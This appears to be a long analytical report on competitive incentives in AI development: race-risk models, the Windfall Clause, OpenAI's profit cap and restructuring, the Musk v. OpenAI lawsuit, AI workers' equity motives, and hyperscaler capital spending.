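In Gan's model, a head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but does not guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time. Each lab also has a business that keeps its value if a rival wins, but not if there is a catastrophe. In the main scenario, the prize is half of the total value at stake, and three racing labs run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to 49 percent if the prize is a quarter of the value and rises to 81 percent if it is three quarters. If speed had no effect on who won, the risk would be 12 percent.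 A common rule that set the best pace for the labs as a group would lower it to 6 percent.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75 percent risk at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race as fast as the scenario assumes. The model therefore can't show that the prize drives real labs. Labs also race because each bears only part of the harm it may cause. The contest accounts for 39 to 91 percent of the extra risk from racing, depending on which cause one removes first. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the range is 20 to 69 percent.

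If one cautious lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow down somewhat, but the risk falls only from 75 to 57 percent. The safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would leave the incentive to race in place, because it sets no limit on speed.

Trammell worried that when many companies are close to the frontier, none can risk slowing down. Gan finds the reverse in the extreme case where every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs release their findings late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

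### Evidence from race games

These models show that belief in a large private prize could make AI more dangerous, but not that it has. Their predictions about teams depend on assumed preferences, and nobody has measured the enmity between real labs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, explicitly assumes that racing increases risk.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's most recent move. This fits the Armstrong model, in which the trailing team's willingness to take less care over safety forces the leader to do the same.

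*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind. A safe move takes a company forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, and whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. Unsafe moves add to the risk of a setback, but only the winner faces that risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, the risk also falls only on those who ignore safety. Such games can show that competition makes people reckless with their own prospects, but not how people would act if their recklessness endangered everyone, or whether they would take more risks if the loser got less.

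### The Windfall Clause

If the danger comes from the gap between winning and losing, companies could agree to narrow it before anyone wins. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies make a binding promise to donate part of any extreme profits from advanced AI, with annual profits of 1 percent of world output as a rough threshold. The money would go to people who lose their jobs to AI and to other good causes, so the promise would directly address the fear of an underclass.

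A shorter paper with the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), includes an illustrative schedule that works like income tax brackets.

| Part of annual profits, measured against world output | Share of that part the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that made $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profits.

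Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the promise to the Armstrong model. If the winner donates a share τ of the prize, enmity falls to

e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)

Here d measures how much a company dislikes money going to good causes, on the same scale as enmity. The following figures are for the race in the first row of the table, with public capabilities and a d of 0.2. If the winner donates half of the prize, enmity falls from 1 to 0.56 and the average risk of disaster from 67 to 45 percent. If it donates only the 10 percent that the $5 trillion company would owe under the illustrative schedule, enmity falls to 0.92 and the risk to 64 percent. The schedule would therefore raise a lot of money but reduce the risk only slightly.

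Companies might want to sign a much stronger promise. Without any promise, each company in the same race has a one-in-two chance of winning, and the winner succeeds only a third of the time, so the race is worth about 0.17 to each. If they all pledged the entire prize, none would have a reason to cut corners, and each would be better off as long as d was below 0.83. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain more by signing when the race is more dangerous, and that a company that later learns it is ahead would rarely prefer to have no promise. They avoid the problem of a rival that refuses to sign by assuming that the promise takes effect only once every company has signed.

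Enforcement is the most serious problem. A company could hide profits through accounting or find a loophole in the contract, and one that earned several percent of world output might be powerful enough to ignore a court. If its rivals expect it to evade the contract, the contract won't reduce enmity.

The promise could also weaken incentives to invest. Investors may prefer a company that keeps its profits, so a rival that hasn't signed could raise more money and overtake the signatories. O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to remain competitive and always gain by earning more. Both aims favor low rates, but low rates are also why the schedule does so little to slow the race.

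American directors have to act in their company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise is lawful because extreme profits are unlikely, so its expected cost is small. That argument gets weaker as extreme profits become more likely, so the legal case depends on when a company signs. Governments could tax the profits instead, but a voluntary promise doesn't need a political majority and could pay people in countries without an AI company to tax.

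Sharing money also helps only if the teams are competing for money. It would do little to reassure a lab that wants to control the technology or thinks its rival will cause a disaster. In Tan's example with a disaster cost of 100, the loser would have to receive about 45 percent of the prize before the players waited as long as is best for both. The Windfall Clause would send the money to good causes rather than to the loser.

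No frontier lab is known to have signed a Windfall Clause by late 2026. The closest precedent is OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns, which reserved any excess for a non-profit until the company dropped the cap.

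## OpenAI's founders, their stakes and the move to profit

OpenAI introduced its profit cap in 2019, a little over three years after its founders set it up as a charity with no investors. Elon Musk, one of the founders, later sued the others, and the case made public many of their emails and parts of a private journal. Outsiders can therefore read more about what these founders privately wanted than about the founders of any other frontier lab.

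### From a charity to a capped company

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015, after concluding that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. They agreed that nobody should profit privately from the organisation and that a foundation should own its technology, according to the judge's summary of the facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a pre-trial ruling from January 2026. Musk gave about $38 million, most of it by early 2018. The founders hoped to make AGI's arrival safer, but they also added a competitor, which usually makes a disaster more likely in the Armstrong model.

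By 2017 the founders had learned that AGI would cost far more than they had expected. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails from this period in a reply to the lawsuit, choosing ones that supported its side. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that researchers could now combine hundreds of chips to run a single very large experiment, so a lab needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware as before to compete. A month later he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models. The equipment would cost up to $12 million, and running it for a year would cost another $5 million to $6 million. He wrote that he had reason to believe AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

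A for-profit company could raise such sums by selling shares, and all four founders were willing to create one. They disagreed over who would control it. Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the equity and the post of chief executive, and wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control". He expected his influence to fall to about 25 percent as the board grew. On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever emailed him that they could not accept a structure that might give one person absolute control of AGI. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. He later proposed that OpenAI join his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

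Two months later OpenAI published a charter promising that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Brockman had written to Musk in January, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." A lab that meant this promise would have an enmity near zero towards such a rival, because it would consider the rival's success nearly as good as its own.

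However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, and the charter leaves the details to later agreements. A lab that considers itself the safest could keep racing without breaking this promise. The promise also does little when several labs are about equally advanced, since OpenAI would not know which one to help.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. The subsidiary could take outside investment, but it capped what investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. In total, private returns could exceed $250 billion before the nonprofit received what was left. Musk later called the cap "illusory". The cap left room for enormous private fortunes, but it also reserved something for the public if AI became as profitable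 as people who fear a permanent underclass imagine.

### How a cap changes what an investor wants

Microsoft became the largest investor, on terms that FindLaw's copy of the order sets out.

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

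The multiples fell as OpenAI became a safer investment. The 2023 cap was set to rise every year, and after ten increases Microsoft could have received about $370 billion from that investment alone.

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 can illustrate how a cap could affect the incentive to race. Suppose that without a cap the investment would have earned Microsoft a tenth of everything OpenAI paid out, and that OpenAI can either proceed carefully or race. Racing doubles the chance of an extreme success, in which OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, but also makes it more likely that OpenAI fails and pays nothing. The probabilities are illustrative.

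| OpenAI's total payout | Chance if careful | Chance if racing | Microsoft gets with the cap | Microsoft gets without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| $200 billion | 60% | 40% | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| $10 trillion | 5% | 10% | $20 billion | $1 trillion |
| **Expected return if careful** | | | **$13 billion** | **$62 billion** |
| **Expected return if racing** | | | **$10 billion** | **$108 billion** |

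Under the cap, Microsoft earns no more from an extreme success than from an ordinary one, so it should want OpenAI to be careful. It should want OpenAI to race if there is no cap, even though OpenAI would then fail half the time.

The cap does not change the incentive to reach the first $200 billion. If Microsoft would get nothing from a rival's victory, it still wants OpenAI to win. In the Armstrong model, an investor who cares only about this holding has an enmity of 1 with or without the cap, because the holding is worth nothing after either a rival's win or a disaster. The cap lowers enmity only if the investor also cares about something else. Suppose the investor values safe AI at $10 billion, whoever builds it. Winning is then worth $30 billion with the cap and $1,010 billion without it, so enmity is 0.67 with the cap and 0.99 without it. If both teams in the earlier two-team race with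 public capabilities had these levels of enmity, the cap would lower the average risk of disaster from 66 to 52 percent.

But OpenAI's rivals had no such cap. In that model, the trailing team's enmity determines the leader's level of safety, so a cap that only OpenAI accepts makes the race safer when OpenAI is behind and does almost nothing when it is ahead. And the nonprofit's board, not the investors, had the final say on how careful OpenAI was. The nonprofit would have received everything above the cap, so it had its own reason to want an extreme success, though it would have had to spend the money on its mission.

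### Why OpenAI removed the cap

Altman was discussing a new structure with Microsoft by February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One aim then was to take formal control away from the nonprofit. The restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit in formal control. According to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 percent of the company and the power to appoint and remove every director, while Microsoft held 27 percent. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Its investors and employees hold ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

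Altman explained the change in a May 2025 letter to employees. He wrote that capped profits had made sense when it seemed one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. At the trial a year later, OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports.

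A cap matters most when one company earns a vast amount, as the argument about many companies holds. But nobody would have gained much from removing the caps if returns weren't expected to reach them. In 2025, the caps on Microsoft's three investments totalled just over $100 billion. In January 2026, OpenAI put the foundation's 26 percent at about $130 billion, which makes Microsoft's 27 percent worth about $135 billion. So the caps had begun to limit Microsoft's returns even though OpenAI's commercial success fell far short of replacing human labour. Investors therefore had an ordinary reason to want the caps removed, and the removal doesn't show that anyone expected an AI company to own the future.

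The need for capital is a more convincing reason. After the restructuring, OpenAI raised $122 billion from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others, more than nine times what Microsoft had put in under the three capped agreements. ChatGPT's success would have attracted investors anyway, so the increase can't be credited to the restructuring alone. But it fits the concern that O'Keefe and colleagues had about the Windfall Clause, that a company which limits its profits may lose investors to one that doesn't. The cap hadn't stopped the race, and if OpenAI removed it for that reason, the race was part of the cause.

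Removing the cap also changes who would benefit if OpenAI became extremely successful. The comparison below assumes that the old overall cap was exactly $250 billion and that the foundation keeps its 26 percent stake.

| OpenAI's total payout | Nonprofit's part under the old cap | Nonprofit's part now |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $130 billion |
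| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement only if the total payout stays below about $338 billion. The actual cap was higher than $250 billion and rising, so the true break-even point is higher. The foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years, which would improve its position in the last row. Even so, most of a $10 trillion payout would now go to shareholders, whereas the old structure had reserved it for a charity. People who fear a permanent underclass have reason to regret that change, which also gives OpenAI's shareholders a stronger reason to want the company to win.

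### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of taking his donations for a charity and then enriching themselves by turning it into a business. He sought up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, the removal of both men and an end to the for-profit conversion. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Musk vs. Altman* that he wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Sam Brunson, a law professor who specialises in nonprofits, told her that donors generally can't sue when a charity changes course, unless someone lied to them to get the money.

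On May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said substantial evidence supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk had three years to sue from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong, so he had to show that he could not have known of it before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019.

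Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether the founders' motives were good. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The verdict left one part of the case open, which SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) describes as the question of whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law when they raised money.

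### Brockman's journal

Brockman has kept a journal since 2010 to think through decisions. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman told the court he wrote it for himself. He had nobody to impress, so the journal is better evidence of motive than a speech or an interview. But people also write down thoughts they never act on, and each side in the lawsuit picked its passages from hundreds of pages.

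During the negotiations of September 2017, Brockman wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon". He asked himself whether Musk was the leader he would choose, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". It is unclear from the passage whether Musk's control or his own fortune mattered more to him. In November, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that he and his colleagues were thinking of switching to a for-profit.

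Musk's lawyers emphasized an entry from November 6. Brockman wrote that he and his colleagues could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a public purpose. Some press accounts dropped the "if" and reported that he had called the commitment a lie. Longer extracts in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) show him deciding what to tell Musk, who was demanding a commitment. In that context, the sentence reads as a reason not to make a false promise.

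The context does less to soften another line from the same entry, in which Brockman imagined turning OpenAI into a for-profit without Musk. He wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He and Altman had already assured Musk in September that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive. She was deciding only whether the case should go to trial, and at that stage a judge has to interpret the evidence in favour of the side seeking a trial.

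Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer asked why Brockman had not given most of it to OpenAI's foundation. In an earlier deposition, Brockman had acknowledged that becoming a billionaire was a motivation, secondary to the mission, but said that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). He also admitted that he had never donated the $100,000 he mentioned in an early email asking others for money.

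His ranking of the two motives is hard to check, because by 2026 the mission and the money had both given him reason to build OpenAI for years. They conflicted most clearly in 2015, when he joined a charity that could never have made him a billionaire, and again once he had far more than $1 billion and could give the rest away. He seems to have chosen the mission in 2015, but by May 2026 he had kept nearly all of the money.

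### Wealth, control and computing

The strongest evidence that money influenced the negotiations is the September 20 email to Musk, rather than the journal. In it, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had raised no objection to Musk's control because they thought their own equity was good enough. The admission is probably true, because it was embarrassing to volunteer in the middle of a negotiation. The two or three years they mention is how long founders might wait for a start-up's shares to become valuable, and it has no obvious connection with a day when AI replaces human labour.

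The same email is good evidence that they feared one person might control AGI. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create one. They now thought Musk could too. They also asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They lost their largest donor by refusing Musk, which suggests the fear was sincere. But refusing him also protected their influence and, if the journal is accurate about "the economics", their money.

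Musk expressed a similar fear in his emails but had a different use for a fortune. According to OpenAI, he told the others that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. In January 2018 he warned that without dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". This is the closest the emails come to the idea of a lasting division between winners and losers, though the division is between companies rather than classes of people. Someone who believed this would be hostile to Google and have a strong reason to race. By 2023, when Musk started a competing lab, xAI, the fear that one company would control AGI had helped create two more companies trying to build it.

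OpenAI explains its move to profit mainly by its need for capital, and its emails support this over the long run. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that wealthy people were willing to donate but far more willing to invest, and that OpenAI was losing staff almost entirely over pay. In December 2018, Musk wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". But a shortage of money can't fully explain why Brockman wanted a for-profit company so urgently in the autumn of 2017. In the November 6 entry, he put the need for 2018 at no more than $150 million and wrote that, for the moment, "more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

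OpenAI needed billions because its founders thought it mattered who built AGI first. When Sutskever asked for more chips in July 2017, he wanted OpenAI to have the best results each year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough funding, he wrote, they had a real chance to set the conditions "under which AGI is born". A lab content to do good research a few years behind Google could have managed with much less.

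These documents are therefore good evidence of a developer race and of founders who also hoped to get rich from it, but they offer little evidence that the founders feared joining a permanent underclass. The passages that the judge summarised and that OpenAI published don't mention wages, automated jobs or a date after which nobody could get rich. When Brockman wrote of the "only chance" in his September entry, he meant a chance to get away from Musk. $1 billion is also far more than anyone would need for protection. If Scott Alexander is right about hundredfold growth, a few hundred thousand dollars in shares would have protected Brockman very well.

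The journal's hundreds of pages could still contain a passage about lasting exclusion. Neither side had much reason to look for one, because Musk's lawyers were looking for greed and deceit, and OpenAI's lawyers were looking for context that would excuse that behavior.

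## Why researchers and young engineers join AI companies

OpenAI's founders argued over control and money in 2017, years before "permanent underclass" became a joke in San Francisco. Some people who join AI companies now say they do so because they fear ending up in that underclass. The most direct evidence comes from the journalist Jasmine Sun, who asked them why they joined.

### How Sun did her interviews

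Sun spent two and a half months on her New York Times essay and its 50-odd interviews, according to jasmi.news. The essay grew partly out of a personal project, which she described to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026. She talked off the record for an hour each with researchers from frontier labs, both friends and strangers, and asked how they thought AI would change the world. She also asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left.

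People in the industry disagree about whether AI will create an underclass or more jobs than ever in the long run. But the vast majority of those Sun knows expect it to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years, with young people and office workers hit especially hard.

Sun worked at Substack for four years, mostly as a product manager, and she told Truex that many of her friends are in technology. This gives her access that most reporters lack, but it also means that many of her sources come from her own social circle. The researchers spoke off the record, so nobody else can check what they said, and Sun doesn't say how many gave each reason. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), a reprint of her essay on the website CuencaHighLife, reports that industry sources were gloomier about jobs in private but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic".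 This is a reason to trust the private answers, because sources who were exaggerating the threat to make AI sound powerful would have wanted her to quote them.

### The fear of having no stake

Sun says she would not have written the essay without many conversations with young workers who had decided to seek jobs at AI labs because they feared ending up in a permanent underclass. She reports that people in AI tell one another that anyone without equity in a frontier company will have no economic leverage later, and that their children will suffer too. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that people expect "not that many opportunities to make money in the future", so some take jobs they find distasteful. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder who dropped out of Stanford, said his peers see this year as the "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

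Even a job at a lab may not pay wages for long. Dario Amodei has written that Anthropic is considering what to do for its employees, and that it may be feasible to pay people long after their work has stopped being valuable. An engineer who takes this seriously has reason to care more about shares than salary.

Sun has watched many independent writers, policy thinkers and advocates in her community leave for AI labs. A close friend, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI labs, and had chosen dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. This is one student's estimate for one cohort at a university close to the labs, so it is weak evidence about doctoral students elsewhere. It is also weaker evidence of motive than Sun's own conversations, because the friend described what her classmates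 did, not why they did it.

Sun doesn't think most people literally believe in a permanent underclass, and she acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that those who mention it may just be worried about having less money when wages fall. That milder worry could still lead someone to join an AI company, because a programmer who expects ten bad years for programmers has nearly as much reason to want equity as one who expects to be shut out permanently.

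Recent layoffs are an even more ordinary cause of some of the anxiety. Sun told Truex that software engineers used to earn six-figure salaries at 22, but that after the layoffs many think they have only a short time left to get a good job and build wealth. People felt the same in earlier tech slumps, when nobody expected machines to take all the work.

### The other reasons they gave

Hope was probably a more common motive than fear. Sun asked lab researchers why they were building something that they thought would eliminate millions of jobs and that some of them estimated had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. She thinks they most often answered that they expected AI to cure diseases, make people live much longer, lower the price of almost everything and free people from work they dislike.

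Many also thought that somebody would build AGI whatever they did. A researcher at Anthropic might worry about the consequences but reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic stopped, so it was better to be inside and make the technology safer. In Sun's version, the researcher adds, "might as well get my bag", slang for making money. Such a researcher might have taken the job even without the financial stake. But believing that AI is inevitable also removes the main moral objection to the job, which makes it easier to take it for money or out of fear.

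Independent work has drawbacks unrelated to automation. According to Sun, it pays less than a lab job and offers less professional community, and colleagues in journalism and policy often mock people who take existential risk seriously. A policy researcher who moves to a lab may mainly want respect and a steady income. Sun worries about such moves because she thinks nobody can do credible journalism or policy advocacy on AI while working for an AI company. If she is right, competition for jobs with equity also harms the public by weakening outside scrutiny of the labs.

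### What the jobs have paid

In 2025, Meta offered researchers at OpenAI and other leading labs pay packages of more than $100 million to join its "superintelligence" team, as Fortune (2025) reported. Few people received such offers, but many more became rich because the shares they received as pay rose in value and their employers let them sell some.

Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*, reported that about 400 people could sell OpenAI shares to the Japanese company SoftBank, for up to $10 million each. In October 2025, OpenAI raised the limit to $30 million at investors' request, and more than 600 current and former employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion. These are Wall Street Journal figures, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. The average seller received about $11 million, but around 75 people sold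 the full $30 million each, about a third of the total, and the rest averaged roughly $8 million. Employees had to hold their shares for two years before selling, so for many this was the first chance to sell since the release of ChatGPT.

Anthropic was planning a similar sale in February 2026, at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). It went public on November 19 at $83 a share. Staff held options on about 1.77 billion shares and stock units that would become another 1.03 billion, according to the prospectus figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At $83 a share, these come to $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

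That average overstates what a typical employee has, for two reasons. First, staff have to pay to use their options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, puts the average price at $2.91, so using them all would require about $5 billion. The larger problem is that early employees' large holdings pull the average up. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million each and 600 had more than $100 million. If so, the typical employee had a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, gives a figure of 400 or more early hires with at least $100 million. All of these fortunes are on paper and rise and fall with the share price.

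The claim that about 10,000 people in AI can now afford to retire comes from a post on X by Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Das wrote that roughly 10,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had each reached more than $20 million, The Decoder reports. A person with $20 million who spends 4 percent of it a year has $800,000 to live on. Das's estimate is rough, but the figures for Anthropic alone make it believable.

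Das also described everyone else as asking why they should "work at all for peanuts", wondering whether it is too late to join Anthropic or OpenAI, and looking for the next stock that will rise tenfold. Talk of a permanent underclass is spreading among the younger ones. But regret at missing a fortune that a former colleague made would produce much the same rush to join AI companies as fear that machines will make everyone's work worthless.

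### Whether pay alone explains the moves

Sun argues that an ordinary liking for money can't explain why so many people are moving to so few labs. This is her least convincing argument, because the labs offer unusually large sums. Suppose a doctoral student can spend two more years on a stipend of $50,000 or join a lab that pays $400,000 and grants shares with a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 million. The shares alone have an expected value of $1 million, so the student could leave without any theory about future wages. The labs also had many new jobs to fill. Anthropic grew from fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024 to more than 5,000 less than two years later, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026).

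Sun's conversations with people about their own reasons are better evidence. They make it likely that the fear influenced some choices, but not that those people would have chosen differently without it. The two explanations predict different behaviour mainly when the best-paid job isn't the one that provides a stake.

| Situation | If people mainly want high pay | If people mainly fear exclusion |
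|---|---|---|
| A trading firm offers more in cash than a lab offers in cash and shares | They take the cash | Some take the shares |
| Employees may sell their shares | They sell some to spread their risk | They keep them or buy other AI assets |
| An employee already has $10 million | They stay while the pay is good | They feel safer and can leave |
| A candidate decides that AI will take decades longer | The job is less attractive only if its shares lose value | They are in less of a hurry to join |
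| A lab's shares go on sale to the public | The job stays attractive if total pay holds up | The job loses part of its appeal, because anyone can buy a stake |

OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, although the company would have allowed them to sell more than $10 billion. They may have kept the rest because they feared losing their stake, or because OpenAI's share price had been rising fast and they expected it to rise further.

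*OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that several of the sellers put remaining shares into donor-advised funds, whose money can go only to charity. Anthropic's staff have committed billions of dollars to nonprofits, many of which work on preventing AI catastrophes. These gifts show that the donors are not trying to own as much as possible and do not think they need every share for protection. But an employee with $10 million could give away half and keep $5 million, which would become $500 million if the economy and share values grew as much as Scott Alexander imagines. The gifts are poor evidence of what the donors feared when they applied for the job and owned very little.

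Records of job offers, including those that candidates turned down, would be much more useful if they listed cash and shares separately. Researchers would also have to ask candidates what they expect to happen to the share price and to wages, because someone who accepts less cash for more shares may just think the company will do well. If two candidates were equally optimistic about the share price, but the one who expected wages to disappear gave up more cash for shares, that would suggest that fear of falling into a permanent underclass influenced the choice.

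Now that Anthropic is listed, an engineer who wants a stake in it can work for a trading firm and buy shares with the salary. If engineers with higher offers elsewhere become less willing to join Anthropic, the chance to own part of it was probably one of the attractions. This test has to compare offers of equal value, because the job has also become less lucrative. Staff with options at $2.91 had gained more than 27 times that price by the listing, and a new employee who receives shares at the market price can't expect a similar gain.

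The listing will also show what people do once they are financially secure. Anthropic reportedly let employees other than the founders sell a limited part of their shares from the first day. If they stayed in a job that worried them mainly because they feared poverty, many could now afford to quit. Those who stay may still want to be richer than their neighbours, but they no longer need the job to avoid poverty.

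### Long hours

Sun writes that Anthropic employees muse about a future without work "while pulling 80-hour workweeks", and that many engineers leave several AI agents running overnight. This is a reporter's observation, not a measured average, so it doesn't show that people at AI companies work longer hours than, say, young lawyers or bankers.

Fear of exclusion is a better explanation for joining a lab than for working such long hours there. At the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, the stock market valued the company at $1.27 trillion, and an employee with the average holding owned about 0.004 percent of it. If that employee's extra evenings add $1 million to the company's value, their shares gain about $40. The long hours are more plausibly due to pressure from colleagues, interest in the work, belief in the mission or fear of losing the job before receiving all their shares. A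 founder who owns half of a start-up gains $500,000 from the same $1 million increase, so the "996" schedule makes more financial sense for founders.

### What AI workers do with their savings

An engineer who expects AGI soon might save more if they foresee a lasting oligarchy, or less if they foresee abundance or catastrophe. A survey covering only when people expect AGI and how much they save might find no effect, even if the belief had changed everyone's behaviour, because the increases and decreases in saving could cancel out. It would also need to cover what people expect to happen after AGI.

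AI employees are a poor example of a savings race like the one in Maresca's model, where households give up most of their consumption. An Anthropic employee whose options rose from $2.91 to $83 became rich without cutting their spending. These workers mostly gave up time, other careers and, for some, their scruples. People without access to such jobs would have to spend less or take bigger risks with what they have.

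Young people seem to be taking such risks, but AI is only one possible cause. Sun told Truex that many in her generation distrust institutions, think the system is rigged, and bet on cryptocurrency and sports to get as much as they can now. In financial records, these bets would look much like the large risks that Trammell and Patel advise taking before the transition.

### How employees' shares affect the race between labs

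An employee's stake can also affect how cautious they want their company to be. Suppose an engineer's entire fortune is in one lab's shares, which will be worth $100 million if that lab wins and nothing if a rival wins or there is a disaster. If the engineer cares only about money, their enmity in the Armstrong model is 1. If they had sold half the shares and bought a broad fund that would be worth $50 million whichever lab won safely, their enmity would be 0.5. In the two-team race with public capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 would cut the average risk of disaster from 67 to 42 percent, if both labs acted on such preferences. Share sales that let employees diversify may therefore make a race slightly safer, even though the fortunes from those sales attract more people to the labs.

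Engineers have some influence over a lab's safety policy, even though they don't set it, because so few people can do their work. Sun told 80,000 Hours that even an executive who didn't care much about safety might pretend to, because many of the best researchers care and would otherwise go elsewhere. Staff who joined mainly for a financial stake would put less of this pressure on a lab, which would have more need to convince them that it would win.

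## Data-centre spending and investment funds that bet on advanced AI

The companies that build data centres for AI risk hundreds of billions of dollars a year, whereas an engineer who joins a lab for its shares risks a few years of work. If anyone is acting as though losing would be ruinous, it should show in these companies' accounts. Five American companies do most of the building. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects figures for their capital expenditure, which is what they spend on buildings, chips and other long-lasting assets.

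| $ billions | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| **Total** | **155** | **226** | **381** | **755** | **1,090** |

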